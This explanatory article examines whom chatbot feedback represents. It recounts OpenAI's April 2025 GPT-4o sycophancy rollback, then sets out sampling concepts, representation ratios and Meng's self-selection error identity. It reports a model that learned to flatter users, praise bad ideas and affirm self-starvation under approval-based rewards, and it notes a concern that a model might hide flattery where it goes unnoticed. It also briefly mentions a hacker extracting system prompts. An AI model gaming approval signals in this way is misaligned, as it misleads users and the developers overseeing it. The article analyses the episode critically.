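# How representative is the feedback that AI developers use to change model behavior?

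## How feedback changes a released model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers keep changing these models after release, adjusting the length and warmth of replies, how readily the model refuses requests, and how often it contradicts the user. Feedback drives many of these changes: the thumbs that users click under a reply, experiments on what brings people back, votes on public comparison sites, angry posts, newspaper stories, and requests from paying customers.

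Each of these sources reaches some people and misses others. Treating the feedback as what all users want is sometimes reasonable and sometimes badly wrong, depending on who gave it and what the developer does with it.

### From base model to update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most useful public description of how a company revises a chatbot. It is a postmortem on a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) predicted that people would cite it as one of the best summaries of how such release decisions happen. The postmortem covers one company in one spring, and practice elsewhere may differ.

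OpenAI starts with a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. It first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call these stages post-training, and each update involves a new round. In the year after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates aimed at its personality and helpfulness.

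OpenAI uses several reward signals at once. It asks whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The company does not give its formula, but the textbook way to combine such scores is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, each r a reward signal and each w its weight. An invented example shows why the weights matter. A user asks about a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on approval, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. In the second case, the developers rewarded flattery without intending to, because they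 gave approval more weight.

Before launch, a candidate model goes through four kinds of check at OpenAI:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of test questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced model designers talk to the model and judge how it behaves.
- Safety evaluations look for serious harm. In early 2025 the ones that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.
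- An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions and compares what they do. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, choices between side-by-side replies, and usage patterns.

Lambert puts the number of separate measurements in the hundreds. Of the four checks, only the A/B test draws on ordinary users.

If the candidate passes, the company releases it to everyone. If the model then misbehaves, staff can restore the previous version (a rollback). They can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. An edit takes effect quickly but does not change the trained model.

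### Where feedback enters

| Channel | What the developer sees | Who can appear in it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one response | Users who choose to click |
| Comparisons inside the chat | A choice between two replies to the same prompt | Users who get a comparison and answer it |
| A/B tests and usage figures | Differences in behavior between versions, including retention, the share of users who come back within a set time | Users of the versions under test |
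| Arena votes | A choice between two anonymous models on a public site | Visitors to that site |
| Social media and press | Complaints, praise, screenshots, reported cases | People who post, and people whom reporters find |
| Emails and customer requests | Individual accounts and demands | People who write in, and customers with a contact at the company |

Developers use these signals in three ways, most directly for training. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on a method that OpenAI staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

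Developers can also use feedback to decide whether to launch a model. According to the same Wall Street Journal report, early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals showed little gain on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they did far better than expected when OpenAI placed an anonymous version on LM Arena, the best-known public site for comparing models. That success encouraged engineers to keep using the signals in later updates.

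The third use of feedback is to trigger a reversal, and the feedback may be complaints or usage data. In July 2026, users of the new ChatGPT Work complained that it used up their limits too quickly and hid familiar features. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* describes staff spending 24 hours reading feedback, analyzing usage and talking to users before they changed the default settings. Usage data seems to have mattered more when OpenAI removed GPT-5's router, which chose the model that answered each question, from the free plan and the cheap Go plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a source who told WIRED that the router had hurt daily active user numbers because the slower models could take minutes to reply. OpenAI itself cited user feedback.

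### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One episode involving sycophancy includes all three uses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, for instance through flattery or excessive agreement.

For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to reconstruct what happened inside the company. They found that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. There had also been a warning in March, when chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.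 Altman passed the emails on and asked staff to look into it.

OpenAI's engineers were building many versions of the next update, each trained slightly differently. The changes covered memory, fresher data and better use of user feedback. According to OpenAI, one change added a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

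The versions with the best scores on intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Then Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran its vibe check and said that HH felt off. It did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

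The two accounts differ on how plainly the team put this. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had opened a channel on Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. Either way, OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh good numbers against the unease of a few specialists, and it went ahead with the launch because of the numbers.

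The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Over the weekend, users posted many examples of ChatGPT's absurd praise on social media. One had mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff edited the system prompt.

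Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported a possible wording of the edit from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted both versions of the prompt. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI has not confirmed this wording in either of its accounts. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman that such an instruction might not be enough, because the model might learn to avoid flattery only where people would notice it.

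On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reports that it was complete for all users late Tuesday. The rollback restored a March update that staff called GG, which was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

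In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer postmortem, it wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together the changes weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs data probably made this worse. Lambert, writing from outside OpenAI, infers that the company had trained a separate model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to exploit. This is a guess, but it fits OpenAI's account. Lambert also quotes John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply.

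The A/B test was poorly suited to catching any of this because OpenAI had trained the candidate partly to earn thumbs-up clicks and then tested it partly by counting them. A model that pleases people in the moment will do well in both training and the test, so the result added much less independent evidence than it appeared to. The spot check was valuable because the testers applied a different standard.

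After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback before a launch, which would bring in more feedback, but only from people who chose to sign up. It later said it had adjusted training to keep user signals from having too much influence. But the Wall Street Journal reported that in December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said the company should be at the top of LM Arena.

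### Reporting a defect and counting preferences

Some feedback on AI models reports a problem, and some expresses a preference. One report of a problem can be enough to act on, as when a tenant tells the landlord that the stairwell smells of gas. But if a tenant wants the stairwell painted green, the landlord has learned only what that tenant prefers. Much of the confusion about whether feedback is "representative" comes from mixing these two kinds.

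A defect report is a claim that the model did something it should not do. One person's report can be valid if there is a standard that does not depend on popularity and someone else can check what happened. Both conditions held in April 2025, because OpenAI had already instructed its models in the Model Spec not to be sycophantic, and anyone could type a silly business idea into ChatGPT and read the answer. The person reporting the defect need not be typical, or even sincere. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, and the user's pretence does not excuse the reply.

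A preference count is a claim about how many people want something, or what they want on average, such as "Users find the new tone cold." Nobody can establish this from a thousand posts without knowing which people could have posted, how many did, and how those who posted differ from those who didn't.

A defect report doesn't show how often the defect occurs. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes a Reddit user's claim that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. If the account is accurate, that is a serious failure, but it could happen in one in a thousand such conversations or one in three. Estimating the rate requires sampling conversations. OpenAI did this for a related problem after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to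 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

The gas leak example makes the line between defect and preference look clearer than it is. That line depends on a written standard, which the developer writes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples in the spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Praising self-starvation is obviously wrong even without a spec, but to decide how much to encourage a nervous first-time novelist, the developer again has to ask what people want, or what is good for them.

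An update that fixes a clear defect can also make a model worse in other ways. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. These figures do not show that the change in tone caused the errors, but OpenAI released the gains and losses together. It cannot learn from complaints about flattery how many errors users would accept in exchange for a less flattering model.

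### Three sampling terms

For any preference count, three terms from survey research do most of the work.

The **target population** is the set of people whose views a signal is supposed to represent. When a town library chooses its opening hours, its target population is the town's residents, including those who never visit because it closes at five. The choice is harder for a chatbot, whose target population might be everyone who uses the model, everyone who pays for it, or everyone its answers affect.

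**Coverage** is the part of the target population that could have appeared in a signal. A survey that dials only landlines cannot reach households that have only mobile phones, however many calls the interviewers make. An A/B test inside ChatGPT cannot record the views of a user's parents or patients, and Arena cannot collect votes from people who have never visited the site.

**Self-selection** means that people decide for themselves whether to give feedback, so those who do may differ from those who do not. For example, diners who loved or hated a meal have a reason to review it, while those who thought it was fine usually don't. Self-selection also affects thumbs ratings in chatbots, and Lambert has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. Collecting more feedback in the same way does not solve the problem, because the people who choose not to give it are still missing.

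If the people who protested in April 2025 are treated as a sample of everyone who used ChatGPT, the target population was 500 million people a week, by OpenAI's count. Any user with a social media account could have complained, so coverage was wide but incomplete. Self-selection was extreme, because the protesters had noticed a change in tone within two days, disliked it and cared enough to post screenshots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users".

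The best available evidence suggests that most people did not share the reaction of the users who complained, at least at first. The users in the A/B test had used the same model, were not included because they had complained, and on average liked it. But the test captured early impressions, and OpenAI conceded that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Some testers might have tired of the praise after a month. Still, the A/B test was a much better measure of whether users liked HH than the complaints were, and its results favored keeping the update.

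The protesters were still right that the model was faulty. Their screenshots showed it praising bad ideas, which broke OpenAI's own written rules, and this was a fault however many people enjoyed the praise. Before launch, OpenAI had wrongly given more weight to a favorable preference count than to its own testers' report of a defect.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder, and the company restored the old one for paying subscribers. Some of the users who complained had clearly lost something they valued, but their posts could not show how many others felt the same.

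## Deciding whom the feedback should represent

Measuring how many people missed GPT-4o requires deciding whom to count. The group could be everyone who opened ChatGPT in a given week, regular users who had built habits around the old model, or the subscribers whose money OpenAI stood to lose. When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers, it in effect chose the last group, whether or not anyone there saw it as a sampling decision.

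### Six candidate populations

Accounts are the easiest population to count, and companies' announced user numbers are mostly counts of accounts. In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Chinese technology site's summary of a Bloomberg story (IT之家, *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, 2026). The number of people is probably somewhat lower. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person with two email addresses counts twice, and that someone who never logs in counts again after clearing the browser's cookies or switching from a laptop to a phone.

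The model's users are the natural group to represent on matters of taste, such as how warm a reply should be, because they read the replies. But this group changes quickly. OpenAI counted about 500 million weekly accounts around the time of the sycophantic update in April 2025, and at least 700 million of today's weekly accounts were not among them. Even a perfect survey from that spring would therefore describe only a minority of present users.

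Many feedback channels sample messages rather than users by default. A person who sends a hundred messages has a hundred chances to give a thumbs up or down, or to be shown two replies to compare. Counting by message is right for questions about workload, such as which kind of error occurs most often. It is a poor way to find out what people want, because it gives the most active users more weight.

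Paying customers fund the service and can cancel, and they are the right people to ask about usage limits or a paid feature, but they make up only about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that business clients bring in 40% of OpenAI's revenue. However, the person who signs a company's contract may hardly use the product.

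A developer deciding which languages to improve needs feedback that represents the residents of the countries it serves, including people who tried a chatbot and gave up and people who might start using one. Current users are disproportionately people for whom the model already works well enough, so a poll of them will underrepresent the languages it handles worst. Any claim about what "the public" wants also needs feedback from this wider population.

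The broadest group the feedback could represent is everyone the model's behavior affects, including a teacher who marks essays written with the model, a patient whose doctor consulted it, and a person whose face appears in a fake photograph it made. No developer has a list of these people, and which people are affected depends on the behavior.

An invented town of 1,000 adults shows how much the choice can matter. Twenty of the adults subscribe to a chatbot, and each has two accounts and sends 100 messages a week. Another 180 use the free version, and each has one account and sends 10 messages a week. The remaining 800 don't use it. Sixteen of the subscribers, 72 of the free users and 160 of the non-users think the model should write a complete school essay when a pupil asks for one.

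| Population | Share in favor |
|---|---|
| Paying customers | 80% |
| Messages (each person's answer counted once per message) | 61% |
| Accounts | 47% |
| People who use the model | 44% |
| Adult residents | 25% |

Everyone affected would include the town's schoolchildren, whose answer could push the figure either way.

The residents' opinions are the same in every row, but counting messages gives a clear majority in favor, counting people who use the model gives a narrow majority against, and counting all residents gives overwhelming opposition. An analyst who chooses the population after seeing the results can therefore choose the conclusion. Analysts can guard against this by writing down the population beforehand and basing it on the decision being made. The population for a decision about the default tone of replies is everyone who uses the model, while the population for one about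 essay-writing must include at least the parents and teachers who never open the app.

### Messages and people

Chatterji and colleagues give the most detailed public account of who uses ChatGPT. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI and had access to records that nobody outside the company can check. Software classified the conversations without any researcher reading them. The study covers ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when it had about 700 million weekly users, equivalent to around 10% of the world's adults.

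Its best-known finding on age is that users aged 18 to 25 sent about 46% of messages, among users who gave their age. This is easy to misread as "nearly half of ChatGPT's users are under 26". Suppose that young adults make up a share p of users, and that each sends k messages for every one that an older user sends. Then:

young adults' share of messages = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If both groups send equally many messages per person (k = 1), a 46% share of messages means 46% of users. If young adults send twice as many per person, they are 30% of users, and if they send half as many, they are 63%. Chatterji and colleagues do not report k for age groups, so the share of users who are young adults could be well above or below 46%.

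The figure has other limits. Only some users give an age when they register, and nobody verifies it, so a fifteen-year-old who claims to be 18 would be counted in the youngest adult group. The researchers excluded users who said they were minors, users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, anyone not logged in, deleted conversations, and all business and education accounts. These exclusions make sense for privacy, but they remove many schoolchildren and office workers, who have strong reasons to care how the model behaves.

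In 2025 the people who had signed up earliest were still sending the most messages each. They had joined when, as described below, most users had men's names. Newer users also seem to send more messages as they settle in. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Any feedback channel that samples messages will therefore over-represent longer-term users who have got used to how the model behaves.

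OpenAI still publishes its age figures as shares of messages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users under 35 sent the largest share, though older users were gaining. In France and Czechia, the share from people aged 35 and over rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). The company describes this as growing "adoption" among older people. That may be right, but the figures would look the same if no new older users had joined and existing ones had started sending more messages.

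### The representation ratio

A single number can express how far a group is over- or underrepresented. The **representation ratio** is the group's share among users divided by its share in the target population:

R = (group's share among users) / (group's share in the population)

A group that makes up 30% of users and 20% of the population has a ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the group is represented in proportion to its share of the population, and a ratio below 1 means it is underrepresented.

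Published statistics seldom give a group's share among users. They usually give adoption rates, the percentage of each group that uses the product, and these are enough. Write U for the number of users, P for the number of people in the population, and U₁ and P₁ for the same numbers within the group. Then:

R = (U₁ / U) / (P₁ / P) = (U₁ / P₁) / (U / P)

The right-hand side is the group's adoption rate divided by everyone's adoption rate.

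Microsoft publishes the widest set of comparable rates, estimating the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used any generative AI product in a given period. Its world estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 18.8%, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, at 73.3%. The rate was 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the poorer Global South. *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*, an article on the same estimates in the Austrian newspaper Heute, gives 33.0% for the United States.

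| Group, ages 15–64 | Adoption rate | Divided by the world rate | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | 73.3 / 18.8 | 3.9 |
| United States | 33.0% | 33.0 / 18.8 | 1.8 |
| Global South | 16.2% | 16.2 / 18.8 | 0.86 |

If every user had an equal say, a working-age American would on average have about twice the say of someone in the Global South. One might expect a larger gap, given how much English-language debate there is about chatbots.

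A group can have a high ratio and still be a small share of users. The Emirates have the highest ratio in the table but too few people to move a global average much. The Global South has the lowest ratio, but most users live there. For the two regional rates to average 18.8%, the South must have about 79% of the world's working-age people, and therefore roughly 68% of users. Even an unweighted count of all users would consist mostly of people in poorer countries. If a developer's feedback comes mainly from North America and Europe, users elsewhere are being left out at some step between using the model and giving feedback.

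### How far to trust the adoption figures

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates AI use from anonymized usage records on Microsoft's own software, not from a survey. It scales those records up, adjusting for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. An error in the estimate for China alone would change the world rate and therefore every ratio in the table.

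The total is also hard to reconcile with company announcements. Roughly 5.3 billion people are between 15 and 64, so 18.8% is about a billion users of all generative AI products together. But ChatGPT alone had close to a billion weekly users in July 2026. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August, and that Meta had claimed more than a billion for its assistant the previous autumn. It adds that weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable. Some of the mismatch must come from duplicate accounts, users under 15 or over 64, and people who tap an assistant built into another app once and never return. Microsoft's estimate may also be too low.

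If the estimate is too low by the same proportion everywhere, the ratios are unaffected, because the error cancels in the division. It would be more worrying if records from Microsoft's software miss people who only have a phone, who are probably more common in poor countries, and the adjustment does not fully correct for this. The true ratio for the Global South would then be closer to 1 than 0.86 is.

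Household surveys avoid this problem but have others. Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026) reports two figures for Brazil. Microsoft estimated that 19.1% of working-age Brazilians used generative AI in early 2026, while Brazil's AI observatory, drawing on official data, reported that 32% of internet users said they used it in 2025. The figures differ partly because the second excludes Brazilians who are offline, and partly because it relies on what people say about their use instead of measuring it. Exame rightly warns against treating the two as equivalent, and dividing one by the other would not give a valid representation ratio.

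A skew measured for one chatbot may not apply to another. Only 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' sample concerned computer programming, but they cite Anthropic's research putting the share at 33% of work-related conversations with its chatbot, Claude. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the Claude figure excludes conversations unrelated to work, but Chatterji and colleagues attribute part of the gap to differences between the chatbots' users. If that's right, feedback from Claude users would overstate how much chatbot users in general care about programming, and Anthropic would underestimate how much its own customers care about it if it relied on feedback from ChatGPT users.

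### Country and income

Many people in poor countries give no feedback on chatbots because they are not online. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world, are online in 2026, and that 2 billion are not. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, according to IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026). Low-income countries therefore have a representation ratio of 32 / 76, or 0.42, among internet users, even before accounting for differences in chatbot use. Rural residents, 63% of whom are online, have a ratio of 0.83.

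The low-income figure is less reliable than it looks. TV Technology's *ITU* (2025) reports that the agency had put it at 23% a year earlier. The figure rose nine points in a year while the world as a whole gained two, which probably partly reflects revised estimates or a change in which countries count as low-income.

Access accounts for a good part of the North's lead in AI use. Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of people in the Global North and 48.2% in the South have basic digital skills. In early 2026, AI use was 27.5% in the North and 15.4% in the South. Dividing use by skills gives about 39% and 32%, which reduces the North's lead from 1.8 times to 1.2 times. This comparison is rough because the rates refer to different years and age ranges, but it suggests that much of the South's shortfall comes from people who can't yet try a chatbot, and a better rating button will not bring them in.

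Whether the gap in use between rich and poor countries is closing depends on how one measures it. OpenAI says it is, and its *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest. Chatterji and colleagues find especially strong growth in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000. Microsoft says the gap is widening. Both companies can be right. If use triples from 1% to 3% in a poor country and rises from 20% to 30% in a rich one, the poor country's growth rate is four times higher, but the gap still grows from 19 to 27 percentage points.

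The ratio between the two regions' rates matters more for judging feedback than either rate alone. By Microsoft's numbers, the Global North's rate was 1.75 times the South's in the first half of 2025 and 1.78 times a year later. An average person in the South was therefore about as underrepresented at the end of that period as at the beginning, even though the gap between the rates grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points.

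OpenAI's evidence for 2026 consists largely of rankings. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd in messages per person and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. OpenAI cautions that these changes show relative movement, not total use. A country can rise nine places by passing others with similar usage, even as the gap between it and the top countries grows.

Chatterji and colleagues' income comparison also makes ChatGPT use in poor countries look more common than it is among residents, because it divides users by each country's internet population. If a tenth of internet users in each of two countries use ChatGPT, but 93% of people are online in one and 32% in the other, then 9.3% of residents use it in the first country and 3.2% in the second. The comparison is a fair measure of uptake among people who are online, but someone whose target population is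 residents has to convert the figures first.

### Language

Country figures don't show which languages people use. An engineer in Bangalore who writes to ChatGPT in English adds to India's total, but a model that improves for her has not necessarily improved for a farmer who writes in Kannada. OpenAI's June 2026 figures report language separately, assigning each user the language in which they send the most messages. More than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, and the most common of these are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

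English users are still heavily overrepresented. They may make up nearly half of all users, while only a minority of the world's people speak English at all. Mandarin and Hindi, two of the most widely spoken languages, are not in the top three. Mandarin is absent because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Hindi may be absent because many Indians with internet access write in English, although OpenAI gives no figures on this. If so, feedback in Hindi would come from a narrower group than India's large number of users suggests.

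How well a model works in a language seems to affect who uses it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak a language with little digital text to train on, use AI less than others even after adjusting for income and internet access. The adjustment matters because these countries are usually poor, and poverty alone could have produced the pattern. Schooling or the local price of data could still explain some of the remaining difference.

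Some evidence also suggests that people use AI more when it handles their language better. South Korea's user share rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft notes that ChatGPT use surged there after the release of GPT-5, which handles Korean much better. In Japan, accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and adoption later picked up. But OpenAI released a popular image generator in the same period, and Japan's government was promoting AI, so the timing is only weak evidence that better language ability increased use.

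If the language effect is real, it creates a loop that feedback alone cannot break. Speakers of a badly served language stay away, so the developer receives few complaints in that language and can mistake their absence for satisfaction.

### Sex and education

ChatGPT's early users skewed male, but that skew has disappeared, at least in the global average. In the first few months after launch, about 80% of weekly users with a classifiable first name had a typically masculine one. Chatterji and colleagues put the figure at 48% by June 2025. If women are half of the world's adults, the remaining 52% gives them a representation ratio of 1.04. Typically feminine names were still in the majority in OpenAI's 2026 updates.

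The researchers made this estimate by matching names to genders using a worldwide dictionary, American social security records and lists of Brazilian and Latin American names, so the method probably works best in the Americas. They dropped names that were ambiguous or missing from these sources.

An overall balance between men and women can also hide large imbalances within countries. By OpenAI's count, people with women's names send far more messages than people with men's names in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, while people with men's names dominate most in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. These imbalances partly cancel in the total. A developer that checks its feedback for sex and country separately could get both right and still have almost no feedback from Pakistani women, so it would have to check the two together.

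The evidence is weakest on education. Chatterji and colleagues matched about 130,000 accounts with publicly available career information and found that 37% of messages from people without a bachelor's degree were work-related, compared with 46% for those with a bachelor's degree and 48% for those with postgraduate education. These figures don't show how many users belong to each group. People whose careers are visible online are also an unusual sample, and the researchers acknowledge that the results may not hold for all users. Earlier studies they cite from the United States and Denmark found more use of generative AI among people with higher education. Graduates are probably overrepresented among users worldwide, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

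### From users to people who give feedback

All of these ratios compare users with a population. Feedback comes from a smaller group again, and its skew multiplies with the first:

R for people who give feedback = R for users × (group's feedback rate / average feedback rate)

The feedback rate here is the share of users who rate, post or write in. Suppose, as an invented example, that users in the Global South click thumbs-up or thumbs-down half as often as the average user. Their ratio would fall from 0.86 to 0.43, and a developer that looked only at its user statistics would miss the drop.

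Even if the ratio reached 1, a developer could be wrong about what Malian women think, because the feedback would come from those who use ChatGPT. Those users have a phone, a connection and probably a fair command of French, and Malian women who don't use it often lack at least one of these. The two groups may want quite different things from a chatbot.

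## Measuring and correcting the error from self-selection

A representation ratio shows which groups are missing from feedback, but not how much their absence changes the result. The error can be large even when a million people respond.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, explains why a small random sample can describe a whole country by comparing sampling to tasting soup. A cook can judge a pot of any size from one spoonful, as long as the soup has been stirred. Random selection is the equivalent of stirring. When people choose themselves instead, a large sample can be as misleading as a small one.

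### Meng's identity

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its users are satisfied, and uses the share of satisfied users among those who leave a rating. Meng, a statistician at Harvard, showed that this estimate differs from the true figure by exactly

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion, across the whole population. To calculate it, one would score every user 1 for leaving a rating or 0 for not, and 1 for being satisfied or 0 for being dissatisfied, then correlate the two lists. The result is negative if dissatisfied users respond more often, and zero if satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often.

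The share of the population that responds is f. The term containing f is zero when everyone responds, about 10 when 1% of people do, and about 32 when 0.1% do. A low response rate therefore magnifies even a tiny correlation.

The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of people's opinions, which measures how much they differ. For a yes-or-no question, it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share who would say yes, so it is at most 0.5. If everyone agrees, σ is zero and one person's answer would be enough.

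The identity holds however people come to respond, because it only rewrites the definition of the error. The error is the average among respondents minus the average in the population, which equals the covariance between responding and the opinion, divided by f. That covariance is ρ multiplied by the standard deviation of the opinion, σ, and the standard deviation of responding, √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives an error of ρσ√((1 − f)/f). The identity does assume that respondents answer truthfully.

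The number of responses matters only as a share of the population. In a random sample from a population of N people, ρ is typically about 1/√N, or 0.0001 for 100 million users. This cancels the magnification and leaves the usual error of about σ/√n for a sample of n people. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, ρ isn't guaranteed to be that small.

Meng also worked out the **effective sample size**, the size of the simple random sample that would be as accurate as the data in hand:

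effective sample size ≈ f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

For the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated from a large survey that ρ for Trump voters was about −0.005. He guessed that all the polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, an estimate based on their answers would have been about as accurate as one based on 400 people chosen at random.

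A larger sample does help when it approaches the whole population. Meng compares a voluntary dataset covering 80% of a population with a 1% random survey that 60% of people answer. The voluntary data are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. A company that persuades 80% of its staff to rate an AI assistant may be in this position, but a developer with millions of users almost never is.

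### The test on vaccination surveys

Nobody can calculate ρ from the responses alone, because they contain no data on the people who didn't respond. The calculation also needs a figure for the whole population from another source, which is rarely available for opinion surveys. Covid vaccination in the United States was an exception, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, a 2021 Nature article by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, compared three online surveys with that count.

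| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate of adults with a first dose, mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

According to Harvard's summary of the study (2021), the Facebook survey put vaccination at 70% when the CDC's figure was 53%. The survey's published margin of error was too narrow to see on a graph, but by April its effective sample size for the vaccination question was below 10. The Axios–Ipsos estimates had much wider intervals, which contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

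The CDC's count had its own errors, but they would have to be very large to change the result. Even if the count was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's overestimate was still between 14 and 20 percentage points.

Axios–Ipsos did well because Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and lent tablets to members who had no internet at home. Small surveys that recruit less carefully often fail too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the benchmark. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination figures and found that 29 differed by more than chance would explain, with a median error of 9.8 points.

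### A million ratings with the accuracy of eight

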